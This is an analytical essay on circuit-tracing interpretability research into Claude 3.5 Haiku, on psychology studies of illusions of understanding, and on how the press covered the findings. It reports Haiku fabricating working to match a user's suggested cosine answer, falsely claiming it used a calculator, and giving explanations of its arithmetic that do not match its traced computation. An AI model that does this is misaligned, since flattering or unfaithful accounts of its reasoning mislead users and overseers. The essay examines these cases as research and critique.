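In one math problem, Haiku has to multiply the cosine of 23423 by 5. The user claims to have worked out by hand that the answer is 4. Haiku cannot compute this cosine directly, but it writes 0.8 in its working, which leads to 4. In the graph, features for the user's 4 combine with features for the coming multiplication by 5 and activate a "4 / 5 → 0.8" group. Inhibiting that group made Haiku less likely to write a number beginning with 8.

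Lindsey and colleagues also varied the hint, a test that requires no graph. To reach a suggested answer of h, the working has to contain h/5, so a hint of 3 requires 0.6. A model that calculated the cosine would write the same value for every hint, but Haiku's working consistently arrived at the answer the user suggested. In a comparison problem that needed the square root of 64, Haiku got 8 regardless of the hint.

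This is strong evidence that Haiku worked backwards from the hint while presenting the result as a calculation. Calling this "motivated" reasoning is a further claim about why Haiku did so. Ziva Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, a standard reference in psychology, uses the term for cases in which people's goals influence how they search for and evaluate evidence. Haiku's goal might be to agree with the user, but the graph does not show why Haiku attended to the hint. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that the cause is features for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

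Haiku might instead have learned from many worked examples that the steps should lead to the stated answer. To compare the two explanations, researchers could attribute the 4 to an answer key, or have the user say they hope it is wrong. If Haiku worked backwards just as often, researchers could explain the result without assuming that Haiku wants to please the user.

Definitions of planning also give different results for this case. It fits Hanna and Ameisen's conditions, because a representation of the target answer influences both the final answer and the steps before it. Maar and colleagues cite such rationalised working as evidence of implicit planning. Nainani and colleagues' rules would classify the case as "can't say", because the target already appears in the prompt.

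When given no hint, Haiku wrote that it had used a calculator. Lindsey and colleagues call this "bullshitting", the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for speaking without regard for the truth. Readers can tell from the text alone that the statement was false, because Haiku had no calculator. But the researchers' conclusion that Haiku guessed the number depends on finding no calculation in the graph, and they concede that they could have missed one.

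### "Knowing" an answer

To say that a model knows an answer could mean that it has the fact, that it recognises the name in the question, or that it can tell whether it has the fact. The features that suppress Haiku's default "can't answer" response carry the labels "known answer" and "known entity". Four questions help to separate the three meanings:

| Question | Name familiar | Fact available | "Known answer" and "known entity" features | Response |
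|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Jordan's sport | yes | yes | active | correct answer |
| The invented Michael Batkin's sport | no | no | not strong enough to suppress refusal | declines |
| A paper by Andrej Karpathy | yes | apparently not | some weakly active | names someone else's paper |
| A paper by Josh Batson | no | apparently not | known-answer features inactive | declines |

Familiarity and knowledge coincide for Jordan, Batkin and Batson, so the features could be tracking either. Karpathy is a well-known AI researcher, but Haiku did not have a correct answer about him. The features were still partly active, so "familiar name" describes them better than "known answer". The remaining case is an unfamiliar name with an available fact, which a prompt could test by stating that Batkin plays squash and then asking for his sport. If the features became active, they would be tracking more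 than the fame of the name.

When the researchers activated the "known answer" features for Batkin, Haiku named a seemingly random sport, in some cases chess. The features therefore control whether Haiku attempts an answer but do not supply one. In the reverse test, activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make Haiku refuse the question about Jordan. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that their circuit is only part of the mechanism. They also leave open whether Haiku has any deeper awareness of its knowledge or just guesses from the name.

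Jacqueline Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023) helps make the question more precise. Harding argues that a component represents a property only if it carries information about the property, the model uses that information, and the component can misrepresent the property. The features were wrong about Karpathy if they represent "I know the answer", but if they represent "this name is familiar", they were right and the error came later, when the circuit produced an answer based on familiarity. Someone trying to prevent such false answers would need to know which part to repair.

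### The dispute over mental vocabulary

The worry about such words is older than language models. In *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, Drew McDermott (1976) criticised what he called "wishful mnemonics". A programmer who names a procedure UNDERSTAND has assumed what the program was supposed to demonstrate. McDermott suggested calling it G0034 instead and seeing whether anyone could still be persuaded that it implements part of understanding.

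The couplet partly passes this test. If the "rabbit" and "habit" features were called F1 and F2, both would still be active before the line begins, and suppressing F1 would still change the middle and end of the line. Many people would call that a simple plan without seeing the labels. "Considering" is harder to justify, because nothing measured about F1 and F2 shows a comparison. McDermott's programmers also chose names before their programs had achieved anything, whereas researchers label features after looking at when they are active. That makes "rabbit" a less wishful name than "planning", although labels chosen this way can still be wrong.

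Daniel Dennett, in *The Intentional Stance* (1987), judged mental words by how well they predict behaviour. Taking the intentional stance means treating a system as an agent with beliefs and goals and working out what it would rationally do. In *Brainstorms* (1978), he discussed a chess program that a critic described as thinking it should get its queen out early. The description helped predict the program's moves, although no part of the program contained such an instruction.

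On Dennett's view, Haiku counts as a planner if calling it one predicts new behaviour that a simpler description would miss, and finding a "rabbit" feature is neither necessary nor sufficient for that. As an example of such behaviour, a flexible planner should change its chosen ending if the user forbids the word "rabbit" halfway through the line, and adjust the remaining words to suit. The published experiments changed features at the line break but did not test this kind of adaptation.

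David Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, wants interpretability to identify attitudes such as beliefs and desires, not only concepts. A feature for the concept "rabbit" might be active whether a system intends to write the word, expects to read it, or merely associates it with carrots. Hanna and Ameisen observe that their planning features seem to represent the planned word in general, not just when it is being planned. Evidence that a model intends to write a word therefore has to come from what the feature does in the circuit, since its label is the same in every case.

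Researchers who use mental words often treat them as shorthand for measurable effects. Lindsey and colleagues put quotation marks around "thinking about" when they describe the preeclampsia features. Nainani and colleagues say their definitions are neither complete nor exhaustive. A familiar word with a precise definition can be more useful than a long description of features and positions, if readers learn the definition with it.

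Maar and colleagues add that people with limited planning abilities still plan ahead when they speak. If planning always required explicitly comparing alternatives, much ordinary speech might not qualify. They use the same point to answer Kambhampati and colleagues, who argue that a system that spends constant time on each token cannot be doing principled reasoning. Choosing a rhyme a few words ahead may need only a simple heuristic. This is a good reason not to require deliberation for every use of "plan", but it also means that a model's ability to plan a rhyme is little evidence of its ability to plan a long project.

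Later work has used terms that carry even more theory. Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026) opens with the small part of human mental activity that people can put into words and reason with deliberately. The term "global workspace" comes from a theory of human consciousness. A model could have the information-sharing structure that the theory describes without having experiences, so evidence for the structure does not by itself settle whether the model is conscious.

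## Experiments on why explanations and diagrams persuade

A word like "planning" can make readers feel that they understand a circuit before they have looked at how it works. Critics suspect that attribution graphs do the same, creating an illusion of understanding in which readers believe they know more about the model than the graph shows. An explanation can be incomplete without having this effect. Heck (2026), in *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, points out that all scientific explanations are incomplete, and argues that scientists can guard against illusions by treating their explanations as provisional. The criticism is therefore partly about readers, and psychologists can test it.

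### Explaining a zipper

Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil described the illusion of explanatory depth in 2002. They taught people to rate their own understanding from 1 to 7, using shallow, partial and deep explanations of a crossbow as examples. According to *Understanding, fast and shallow*, participants then rated how well they understood 48 things, such as zippers and can openers, and wrote step-by-step explanations of how four of them work. They also read an expert's explanation and answered a question that required knowing the mechanism. Participants rated their understanding lower after trying to explain than before. The first study had only 16 participants, all graduate students at Yale. However, *It doesn't matter if you are in charge of the trees* (Körner, Schütz and Petersen, 2024) found the illusion again in three preregistered studies with 607 people in total.

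General overconfidence doesn't fully explain the result. Wilson notes in *Strength and Persistence of the Illusion of Explanatory Depth* that Rozenblit and Keil found little or no drop in self-ratings for facts, procedures and stories. People who say they know a country's capital or a film's plot are usually about right, but they consistently overrate their knowledge of causal mechanisms, which attribution graphs are meant to show.

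The drop in ratings extends to things people have not tried to explain. Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, asked 240 people to rate their understanding of six devices, explain one of them, and then rate all six again. Ratings fell for all six. In a second experiment, with 327 people, a control group copied out a description of a room instead. Their ratings also fell, by about half as much, so part of the classic effect seems to come from being asked the same question twice. A third experiment, with 264 people, gave similar results for a mixture of devices, natural events and economic questions, so trying to explain a device can also make someone less sure that they understand a natural event.

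Something similar may happen with circuit diagrams, for two reasons. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that people confuse knowing what a device does with knowing how its parts produce the result. A reader who sees an arrow from "Texas" to "say Austin" learns what the step achieves, but may feel they have also learned how the model does it. Rozenblit and Keil also proposed that people focus on a device's visible parts and neglect the hidden ones. A published diagram shows the labelled boxes, but not the error nodes, the attention patterns or most of the features.

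### Neuroscience in words

In 2008, Deena Weisberg and colleagues tested whether irrelevant detail about the brain makes an explanation more satisfying. One of their 18 examples was the "curse of knowledge", the tendency of people who know a fact to overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation for it was that people have trouble taking another person's point of view. The bad one, that people make more mistakes when judging what others know, only restated the finding. Some participants read versions that also mentioned brain scans and frontal lobe circuitry, which added nothing to either explanation.

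The participants were 81 novices, 22 students on a neuroscience course and 48 neuroscience experts. All three groups preferred the good explanations. The neuroscience text led novices and students to rate bad explanations higher. It did not have this effect on experts, who found good explanations less satisfying with the text than without it.

This effect has held up fairly well. *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024) cites a meta-analysis by Bennett and McLaughlin of 60 experiments with 13,800 participants, which found a mild but reliable effect among laypeople. In the paper's own online study, 430 people rated up to four explanations each. The neuroscience text raised ratings mostly among less expert readers, and experts again gave lower ratings to explanations that included it.

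Their classroom results were different. Between 2008 and 2022, 887 biology and biochemistry students each rated one version of the "curse of knowledge" explanation on a scale from −2 to 2:

| Explanation | Without neuroscience text | With neuroscience text |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.83 | 0.28 |
| Bad | −0.04 | 0.07 |

Here the irrelevant text lowered the good explanation's rating and barely changed the bad one's. This was a single example, and in the online study ratings varied about as much across examples as between good and bad explanations. An experiment on attribution graphs that used only the Dallas prompt could therefore easily give a misleading result.

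These experiments show that readers without training often can't tell when lower-level detail improves an explanation. They don't show that attribution graphs mislead anyone, since the labels in a graph are supposed to be relevant. According to *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena*, people also prefer explanations that are longer, involve more causes or add an empty label, and these preferences may matter too. The label in "Haiku answered because its 'known answer' features were active" would be empty if nobody had tested what those features do, but the interventions in the Michael Batkin example give it some content.

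### Neuroscience in pictures

People who worry about persuasive diagrams often cite *Seeing is believing* (McCabe and Castel, 2008), which reported that pictures of brains make research seem more credible. In the first experiment, 156 students read three invented news articles, one with a brain image, one with a bar graph and one with text only. The articles contained bad reasoning. One concluded that watching television improves mathematical skill because both activities involve the temporal lobe. The students rated the scientific reasoning highest in articles with a brain image.

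A second experiment, with 128 students, compared brain images with equally colourful maps of brain activity that looked less like a brain. The brain images did slightly better, but the difference (t = 1.85) falls just short of the usual threshold in a two-sided test. In the third, 108 students read a real BBC article about detecting criminals with brain scans, and those who saw a brain image agreed more with the article's conclusion. The effects in the three experiments were 0.26, 0.20 and 0.40 standard deviations, which McCabe and Castel described as small to medium.

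In *On the (non)persuasive power of a brain image* (2013), Michael, Newman and colleagues repeated the third experiment because it had produced the largest effect. Their ten replications involved 1,971 people, including online workers, students and members of the public. When they combined these results with the original data, they estimated that the image raised agreement by 0.07 points on a four-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.00 to 0.14), compared with 0.26 in the original experiment.

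Michael and colleagues then repeated Weisberg's test of bad explanations five times, with 797 people. Across these experiments and the original study, neuroscience language moved ratings by 0.40 points on a seven-point scale, with an interval from 0.23 to 0.57. That is 6.7% of the scale, compared with 2.4% for the picture. The researchers suggest that the picture may add little once an article's neuroscience language has swayed the reader.

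Cayce Hook and Martha Farah also found that images had almost no effect. In one experiment, described by the Cognitive Neuroscience Society, people read about an invented study of obesity and self-control, illustrated with a brain scan, a bar chart or a photo of cookies. Readers found the research more interesting with the scan but did not judge its reasoning differently. Schweitzer and colleagues (2013) did find an effect when people rated an article with a brain image after one without, so a picture may matter more when readers can compare the two.

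These replications are a good reason to doubt that attribution graphs persuade people just by looking scientific. However, the brain images repeated information already in the text, whereas an attribution graph presents much of the argument itself. If its arrows are wrong, readers get a wrong account of the mechanism, even if the graph's appearance has little effect on them. Studies of people using explanations to do a task are therefore more relevant to attribution graphs.

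### How people use interpretability tools

In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues watched 11 data scientists use two popular tools that show how much each input contributed to a model's prediction, and surveyed another 197. Many trusted the tools too much or misused them, and few could accurately describe what the visualisations showed. The participants built models for a living, so the results suggest that technical training may not be enough to prevent misreading.

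Even a correct explanation can make people worse at noticing errors. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues ran preregistered experiments with 3,800 participants, who estimated apartment prices with help from a model. Some could see how the model calculated its estimate from a few inputs, and they were better at predicting its estimates. But people who could see inside the model were less able to detect and correct its large mistakes. The researchers suspected that information overload was the cause.

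Saliency explanations highlight the words that most influenced a model. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-Based Explanation Over Text*, Hendrik Schuff and colleagues (2022) found that irrelevant features, such as a word's length, affected how important readers thought the word was to the model, even though the highlighting showed its importance directly. The position of a box in a circuit diagram, or the wording of its label, could similarly affect how important readers think it is.

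In *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020), Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal tested whether five types of explanation helped people predict a model's behaviour on new or altered inputs. They found clear benefits in only a few cases, and people's ratings of the explanations did not predict how much the explanations helped. The figure of a quarter of prompts for attribution graphs is based on users' reports of "satisfying insight", which may be a poor guide to whether those users can predict what the model will do.

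### The ELIA user study

The evaluation of ELIA, a web application by Eidt and Feldhus, is the closest thing to a user study of attribution graphs. One of the application's three pages shows a circuit graph with labelled features and an explanation written by a vision-language model. Eighteen computer science undergraduates, most of whom had little or moderate experience with language models, spent about an hour with the application. They rated each page and answered three multiple-choice questions about it.

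Average scores across the three pages were 95% for novices, 98% for intermediate users and 100% for the most experienced. Eidt and Feldhus found no significant link between experience and score (a correlation of 0.30, p = 0.23), and conclude from this that the system reduced barriers to understanding. But with 18 people, a correlation of 0.30 is compatible with anything from a slightly negative relationship to a strong positive one. The scores were also so close to perfect that the questions could hardly separate the groups. The study had no comparison group without the written explanations, and participants often relied on the facilitator for context.

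The students rated the circuit page higher than the page of saliency heatmaps, and in interviews they praised a tool for exploring small parts of the graph. Many found the main circuit graph overwhelming. The study suggests that beginners can answer questions about a circuit page with help, and that they prefer to explore the graph in small pieces. It did not test whether they would notice a false graph.

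ELIA also checks its written explanations automatically, and the checker accepted 297 of 308 claims about circuits (96%). Some checks usefully compare a number or label with the data. Others ask the same language model that wrote the explanation whether a claim is plausible. For example, the checker accepted the claim that early layers encode the fundamental elements of the text, partly because it is "a well-established general principle". A claim that is true of language models in general would pass such a test even if it did not match the graph on the screen.

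### Neurons that changed meaning between datasets

Readers can also be misled when they have read everything correctly, if the method itself produces a false pattern. Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues documented a case in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), a study of an early Google language model. They searched four datasets, including Wikipedia and a collection of books, for the sentences that activated individual neurons most strongly. Labelling a feature usually starts the same way. The top sentences from one dataset often shared an obvious theme, but the same neuron could appear to represent a different theme in another dataset.

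One cause was that each dataset covers only a small fraction of possible English sentences. For example, a neuron might respond to a complicated mixture of properties. In an encyclopedia, the sentences that activate it most strongly might all be about battles, while in a set of online questions they might all ask for advice. A label based on either dataset would fit the examples perfectly but fail to describe what the neuron responds to.

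Transcoder features are sparser than BERT's neurons and usually easier to name, so the problem may be smaller for them. But the mistaken "sum ends in 5" label arose in much the same way, because the examples fitted a simpler pattern. Labelling features separately on several kinds of text would show how often their labels change.

### Readable explanations of random networks

A random network is a useful control because it has learned nothing. If a method gives equally convincing explanations of a trained network and a random one, those explanations cannot be evidence of what the trained network learned.

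Julius Adebayo and colleagues applied this test to image classifiers in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, and looked at how the maps of important pixels changed. Some methods passed, because their maps changed as the network lost what it had learned. Two others, Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, kept producing maps that clearly outlined the object. They behaved much like edge detectors, which find outlines in an image without using the network. People had found the maps convincing because the outlines matched what they would have looked at.

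Thomas Heap and colleagues ran a similar test on language models in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025). They trained sparse autoencoders on transformers with random weights and on normally trained ones, then used a language model to label the features and score the labels. The scores were similar for both kinds of transformer. This can happen because text has structure before any model processes it. The word "Texas" enters a random transformer as a distinctive list of numbers, and enough of that pattern can remain after the random layers for an autoencoder to find a "Texas" feature.

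For attribution graphs, the result is most worrying for features that respond to particular words in the prompt. It matters less for Haiku's preeclampsia features, since the prompt never names that condition, and it does not explain the swaps from Texas to other places. Switching on a "California" feature in a random network would not make it answer "Sacramento". The result is therefore a strong reason not to treat a readable label as evidence of a mechanism, but only a weak reason to doubt conclusions based on specific interventions. An obvious next step would be to train a transcoder on a random model, draw its attribution graphs and see whether people can distinguish them from those of a trained model.

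Interventions can also create illusions. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and Neel Nanda studied experiments that replace one direction in a model's internal state with its value from another prompt. The output can change as expected even if the model does not normally use that direction, because the replacement activates a pathway that is otherwise dormant. A researcher would then credit the wrong part of the model. Circuit tracing uses a different kind of intervention, but its large steering factors raise a similar worry.

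### A test for attribution graphs

As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to have tested whether people can tell true attribution graphs from altered ones. The claim that the graphs create an illusion of understanding is therefore inferred from studies of other kinds of explanations, although it would not be difficult to test directly.

Researchers could collect at least a dozen graphs for which they had already run interventions on the original model, without publishing the results. They would assign each reader at random to one of four versions:

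- the true graph;
- a shuffled graph, with the same boxes and labels but with the arrows rearranged;
- a mislabelled graph, with the correct arrows but with plausible labels taken from other features;
- the prompt and the model's answer, without a graph.

For each intervention, readers would choose which of four outputs the model gave. They would also rate their understanding from 1 to 7. The version without a graph is essential, because anyone who knows American geography could guess that replacing Texas with California leads to "Sacramento". The results might look like this, with invented numbers:

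| Version | Correct predictions | Rated understanding |
|---|---|---|
| True graph | 60% | 5.4 |
| Shuffled graph | 41% | 5.3 |
| Mislabelled graph | 36% | 5.3 |
| No graph | 42% | 3.6 |

In this example, the true graphs contain useful information, since they raise accuracy from 42% to 60%. But readers of the false graphs feel almost as well informed as readers of the true ones, while predicting no better than people who saw no graph. This is what critics mean by an illusion. If readers of the false graphs also gave lower ratings of how informed they felt, the charge would be mostly wrong. If even the true graphs did not improve predictions, then either readers could not use them or the graphs did not match the original model. Asking readers what the graph implies, as well as what the model did, would show which.

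The experiment would not need many people. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 50% and 60% accuracy at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.4) / 0.1² ≈ 384 answers

If each reader makes 12 predictions and the correlation between one reader's answers is 0.1, the researchers need 1 + 11 × 0.1 = 2.1 times as many answers as they would if the answers were independent. This requires about 68 readers per group, or 272 in all, similar to the samples that Meyers and colleagues recruited online. Testing a separate group of interpretability researchers would show whether expertise helps, as it did with the neuroscience text.

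The same readers could take a version of Rozenblit and Keil's test. Half would write a step-by-step account of how the model reached its answer, the other half would copy out an unrelated text, and both groups would then rate their understanding again. A larger drop in ratings among those who wrote an account would suggest they had overestimated what the graph taught them.

### Checking the labels for oneself

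Defenders of circuit tracing can reply that readers can check the evidence behind its diagrams. Anthropic published interactive versions of its graphs, so a reader who doubts that a feature means "Texas" can select it and see examples of the texts that activate it. Readers of McCabe and Castel's articles had no way to check the brain images, and few scientific diagrams come with so much of their supporting evidence.

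The interactive graphs are a strong reply to the charge that the diagrams hide the evidence behind them, but they only help people who use them and know what to look for. Checking a whole graph can take hours, and someone who sees only a box-and-arrow diagram in a talk or an article may never open it. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* warns that trust in an authoritative source can lead people to mistake a shallow explanation for a deep one, and the option of checking may increase that trust. Readers who do check see the same kind of examples that the researchers used, so both can misinterpret a feature whose meaning changes between datasets.

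The proposed experiment could measure how much the interactive graphs help. Half of the participants given wrong labels would also get access to the feature examples, and researchers would record which features they opened. If people who looked at the examples usually caught the wrong labels, the published data would be a safeguard, and the number who never looked would indicate how many readers don't use it.

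## How the 2025 findings reached the press and the public

Anthropic's interactive graphs are open to anyone, but most people who heard about circuit tracing in 2025 probably did so through a news article. Journalists could work from the two papers and from a much shorter announcement, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), which Anthropic published the same day. A few articles can illustrate how qualifications were lost before the findings reached the public, but not how often this happened across all the coverage.

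### The announcement and the papers

Anthropic's announcement acknowledges that even on short prompts the method "only captures a fraction of the total computation", that some of the mechanisms may be artefacts of the tools, and that understanding one circuit takes a few hours of human effort. It doesn't mention that the method gave a satisfying picture for only about a quarter of prompts, or that the published cases come from those successes. It also doesn't explain that the graphs describe a replacement model with frozen attention.

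Lindsey and colleagues call their cases a biased sample, but the announcement at one point describes them as "simple tasks representative of ten crucial model behaviors". "Representative" may only mean that each task is an example of some behaviour, as the couplet is an example of planning, but many readers will have taken it to mean that the results were typical.

Lindsey and colleagues write that in the Dallas example, two-step reasoning "coexists alongside 'shortcut' reasoning". Anthropic's announcement instead presents the two as alternatives, with Haiku combining independent facts "rather than regurgitating a memorized response". VentureBeat's *Anthropic scientists expose how AI actually thinks* repeated the contrast in similar words and did not tell readers that the graph also contained the shortcut.

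### "Claude will plan"

Lindsey and colleagues write that Haiku "often" activates features for planned rhyme words, which it did in about half of the poems they sampled. Anthropic announced this finding as "Claude will plan what it will say many words ahead". In the couplet about a carrot, six words come before the planned word, "rabbit", in the second line. Anthropic was more careful with its other main claims, writing that Claude "sometimes" thinks in a shared conceptual space and "on occasion" makes up an argument to agree with the user.

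The announcement also goes beyond the paper in interpreting the "green" experiment. It calls the result a demonstration of "adaptive flexibility" because Claude can change its approach when the intended outcome changes. But the researchers changed the outcome themselves by altering Haiku's internal state, and the new line no longer rhymed.

Journalists mostly reported the planning result correctly. In TIME, Perrigo (*How This Tool Could Decode AI’s Inner Mysteries*) reported that the result had surprised the researchers and described some of their interventions, including one in which Haiku ended the line with "jaguar" after they suppressed the rhyme sound. In Fortune, Kahn (2025, *Anthropic makes a breakthrough in opening AI’s ‘black box’*) limited the claim to "certain kinds of tasks".

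THE Journal's *AI 'Microscope' Reveals the Hidden Mechanics of LLM Thought* (2025) wrongly told its readers, who work in education, that the model was "effectively reverse-engineering entire lines before writing the first word". At the line break, the researchers found only candidates for the next line's last word, and the model still had to produce the rest of the line one token at a time.

Joshua Batson, a senior author on the paper about Haiku, made the broadest generalisation when he told VentureBeat that planning of this kind is "probably happening all over the place". Kahn wrote that the findings showed how Claude "and probably most other LLMs" work. These hedged guesses were reasonable in March 2025. For rhymes, they have held up only in part, since later teams found signs of planning in many open models but an effect at the line break in very few.

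### A universal "language of thought"

The evidence for shared concepts goes beyond the example of "small" and its opposite. Lindsey and colleagues took paragraphs on a wide range of topics, had Claude translate them into French and Chinese, and recorded which features were active on each version. For each pair of languages and each layer, they measured the overlap with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of features active in both versions by the number active in at least one. If 300 features were active on an English paragraph and 300 on its French translation, with 100 in common, the overlap would be 100/500, or 20%. As a baseline, they also measured the overlap between unrelated paragraphs. Features near the input and output were highly specific to one language, while those in the middle layers were shared more widely. Haiku had more overlap than a smaller model, especially between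 English and Chinese.

In the announcement, Anthropic reports that Haiku shares "more than twice the proportion" of its features between languages as the smaller model does, but gives neither proportion. A rise from 9% to 20% would fit that description and still leave four fifths of the features active in only one of the two language versions. Anthropic also writes that sharing increases with scale, and Perrigo and VentureBeat repeated this as a general trend, although the paper compares only two models.

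The announcement and the articles in Fortune, TIME and VentureBeat all omit a more important qualification. Lindsey and colleagues discuss earlier studies that disagree about whether language models think in English, and they find that English has a special status in Haiku. The shared features for "large" often promote the English word more strongly than its equivalents in other languages. They describe the result as "a multilingual representation in which English is the default output". Perrigo does raise a related concern, that the dominance of English may have shaped the concepts themselves.

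"Language of thought" is also a stronger term than the evidence supports. It is the title of a 1975 book by the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who argued that people think in a mental language with its own grammar. Features that respond to smallness in three languages are evidence of shared concepts, but not of a grammar for combining them. Lindsey and colleagues use a similar phrase in the paper, writing that Haiku "in a sense" translates concepts into a "universal mental language".

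Some writers were more cautious. Kahn reported that Claude doesn't have "completely separate components for reasoning in each language", which is accurate and doesn't depend on a philosophical position. VentureBeat described a single "internal blueprint" for all languages but later quoted the paper's statement that the model uses a mixture of language-specific and language-independent circuits. The programmer Simon Willison, in a blog note also titled *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, wrote that the similar circuits were "hinting at an intriguing level of generalization".

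### How Haiku says it adds

After Haiku answered 36+59 with 95, Lindsey and colleagues asked it to explain briefly how it got the answer. It said it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. They also traced the answer in this longer conversation and found the same features as when Haiku was given only the sum, so the mismatch between its explanation and the traced computation isn't due to Haiku using another method when it talks to a user.

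Part of Haiku's explanation is close to the graph, which contains a step that combines a 6 and a 9. But the graph has no counterpart to carrying the 1, and it contains a path for the rough size of the sum that Haiku did not mention. Lindsey and colleagues think the mismatch arises because models learn to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations in their training data, but learn to do arithmetic in a different way. However, they traced how Haiku produced the answer, not how it produced the explanation. Anthropic is more careful in its announcement, where it writes only that the mismatch "may reflect" this difference.

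PC Gamer's *Anthropic has developed an AI 'brain scanner' to understand how LLMs work* relied on an article in MIT Technology Review and described the two paths and Haiku's explanation correctly. But PC Gamer's headline said the research had found why chatbots are "terrible at simple math", and the text repeated this. Haiku got this sum right, and an unusual method that gives the correct answer doesn't explain why models make mistakes. The article gives no example of a mistake. PC Gamer also concluded that "you can't trust its explanations as to what it has just done". This is a sensible warning, but one sum can't show how often Haiku's explanations are wrong.

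Other journalists described the mismatches between Haiku's working and its internal activity as lies. VentureBeat's full headline said that AI "secretly plans ahead and sometimes lies", and Kahn wrote that Claude is capable of lying about its reasoning to please a user. A liar has to believe something different from what they say. Anthropic writes that Claude "seems to be unaware" of how it adds, which would rule out lying about it. For the cosine problem without a hint, the researchers used the word "bullshitting", which Frankfurt had distinguished from lying. "Lying" fits the version with a hint better, but even there the graph doesn't show an intention to deceive.

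Kahn also attached a quotation to the wrong problem. He reported that Claude invents a reasoning process for easier questions that it can answer almost instantly, and quoted Batson as saying there was "no evidence at all" of the calculation it claimed to have run. In the announcement, that sentence is about a cosine too hard for Claude to compute. On the easier problem, a square root, Claude's written steps matched the graph. Kahn therefore told Fortune's readers that Claude fabricates its reasoning in the kind of case where the researchers had found it faithful.

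### Which caveats survived

The four general news reports differ a great deal in how much they explain about the method:

| Qualification | Announcement | Fortune | TIME | VentureBeat | PC Gamer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model studied was Claude 3.5 Haiku | yes | yes | no | only in a quotation | yes |
| The examples were selected successes | no | no | no | no | no |
| The method captures only part of the computation | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
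| A second model stands in for parts of the original | no | yes | no | no | no |
| The method does not explain attention | no | yes | no | no | no |
| The analysis takes a lot of human work | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

News reports usually repeated the caveats in Anthropic's announcement. Three of the four reports mention that the method is partial, and all four mention the work involved. None mentions the selection of successful cases, which Anthropic left out of the announcement. This suggests that the announcement strongly influenced what the public learned, and that adding a sentence about this selection might have helped.

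Fortune is the exception, because Kahn explained more about the method than the announcement did. He wrote that Anthropic had trained "an entirely different model", that the result was an approximation, and that the method misses shifts in attention that may be critical. A general business magazine had room for these points, so lack of space is a weak excuse for leaving them out.

Some descriptions of the tool were misleading in other ways. Perrigo wrote that researchers could see "in perfect HD" which neurons, features and circuits were active. Researchers can record every number in a neural network, but the features and circuits come from an imperfect imitation of it. Perrigo quoted the caveat about a "fraction" of the computation much later in the article. IBM's *Anthropic's microscope cracks open the AI black box* said that researchers were watching the processes "in real time", but they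 reconstruct them afterwards, over hours.

None of the four news reports quotes an expert from outside Anthropic. In MIT Technology Review, on the day of publication, Will Douglas Heaven quoted Eden Biran, who studies language models at Tel Aviv University. Biran called finding circuits in a model as large as Claude a considerable engineering feat. IBM quoted its own researcher Kaoutar El Maghraoui, who took the results as evidence that the model does more than predict the next token. An independent researcher could have asked how the cases were selected, which did not come up in the interviews with Batson and Chris Olah.

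### Where the headlines got their words

Journalists who write in a headline that Claude "plans ahead" are reporting the research fairly, whether or not "planning" is the right word. They can't be expected to use more cautious language than the scientists they cover. Lindsey and colleagues use "planning" throughout, and write that Haiku forms plans, works backwards from goals and reasons "in its head". The announcement goes a little further, with "thoughts" in its title and a passage about catching Claude "in the act" of making up "fake reasoning".

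The research does not show that Claude 3.5 Haiku plans "secretly", a word the press added. Nobody had asked the model about its plans, and it had no reason to hide them. Headlines also tended to present a result about one model as one about AI in general. *Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps*, a report by the education company DeepLearning.AI, does this in its title, although its subtitle names Claude and its text explains that the researchers replaced some of the model's layers with transcoders. TechSpot named Claude 3.5 Haiku in its opening paragraph, then described the model's ways of reaching an answer as "truly odd, sometimes inhuman".

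The same problems came up again in 2026 with newer methods. In July, Axios' *Anthropic says Claude has carved out its own space to ponder* covered the "J-space", a part of Claude's internal activity that Anthropic says can hold concepts unrelated to what Claude is writing. Axios noted that the research paper uses the word "conscious" more than 200 times but does not call the models conscious. In *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, the writer Philipp Dubach criticised another of Anthropic's interpretability announcements for leaving out three problems acknowledged in the accompanying paper.

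### The argument about predicting words

The findings quickly became evidence in an older dispute about whether language models merely predict words. In 2021, Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues described language models as "stochastic parrots", which string words together by probability, without reference to meaning. Perrigo wrote that the rhyming result ran against the view, held "in at least some quarters", that such models are just sophisticated autocomplete. PC Gamer wrote more bluntly that the models "don't just predict the next word".

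"Predicting the next word" can describe either a model's output or its internal process. Haiku produces one token at a time even when it plans a rhyme. The experiments examined the internal process, and their results count against the idea that a model never represents anything beyond the next word.

One of the paper's authors made this distinction in a comment on the copy of *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* posted to the forum LessWrong. In the author's example, which resembles Hanna and Ameisen's test with "a" and "an", Claude answers "An astronomer" when asked what to call someone who studies the stars. The author called this "very, very small scale planning" and argued that training a model to predict the next word encourages it to look further ahead, because planning is part of predicting well.

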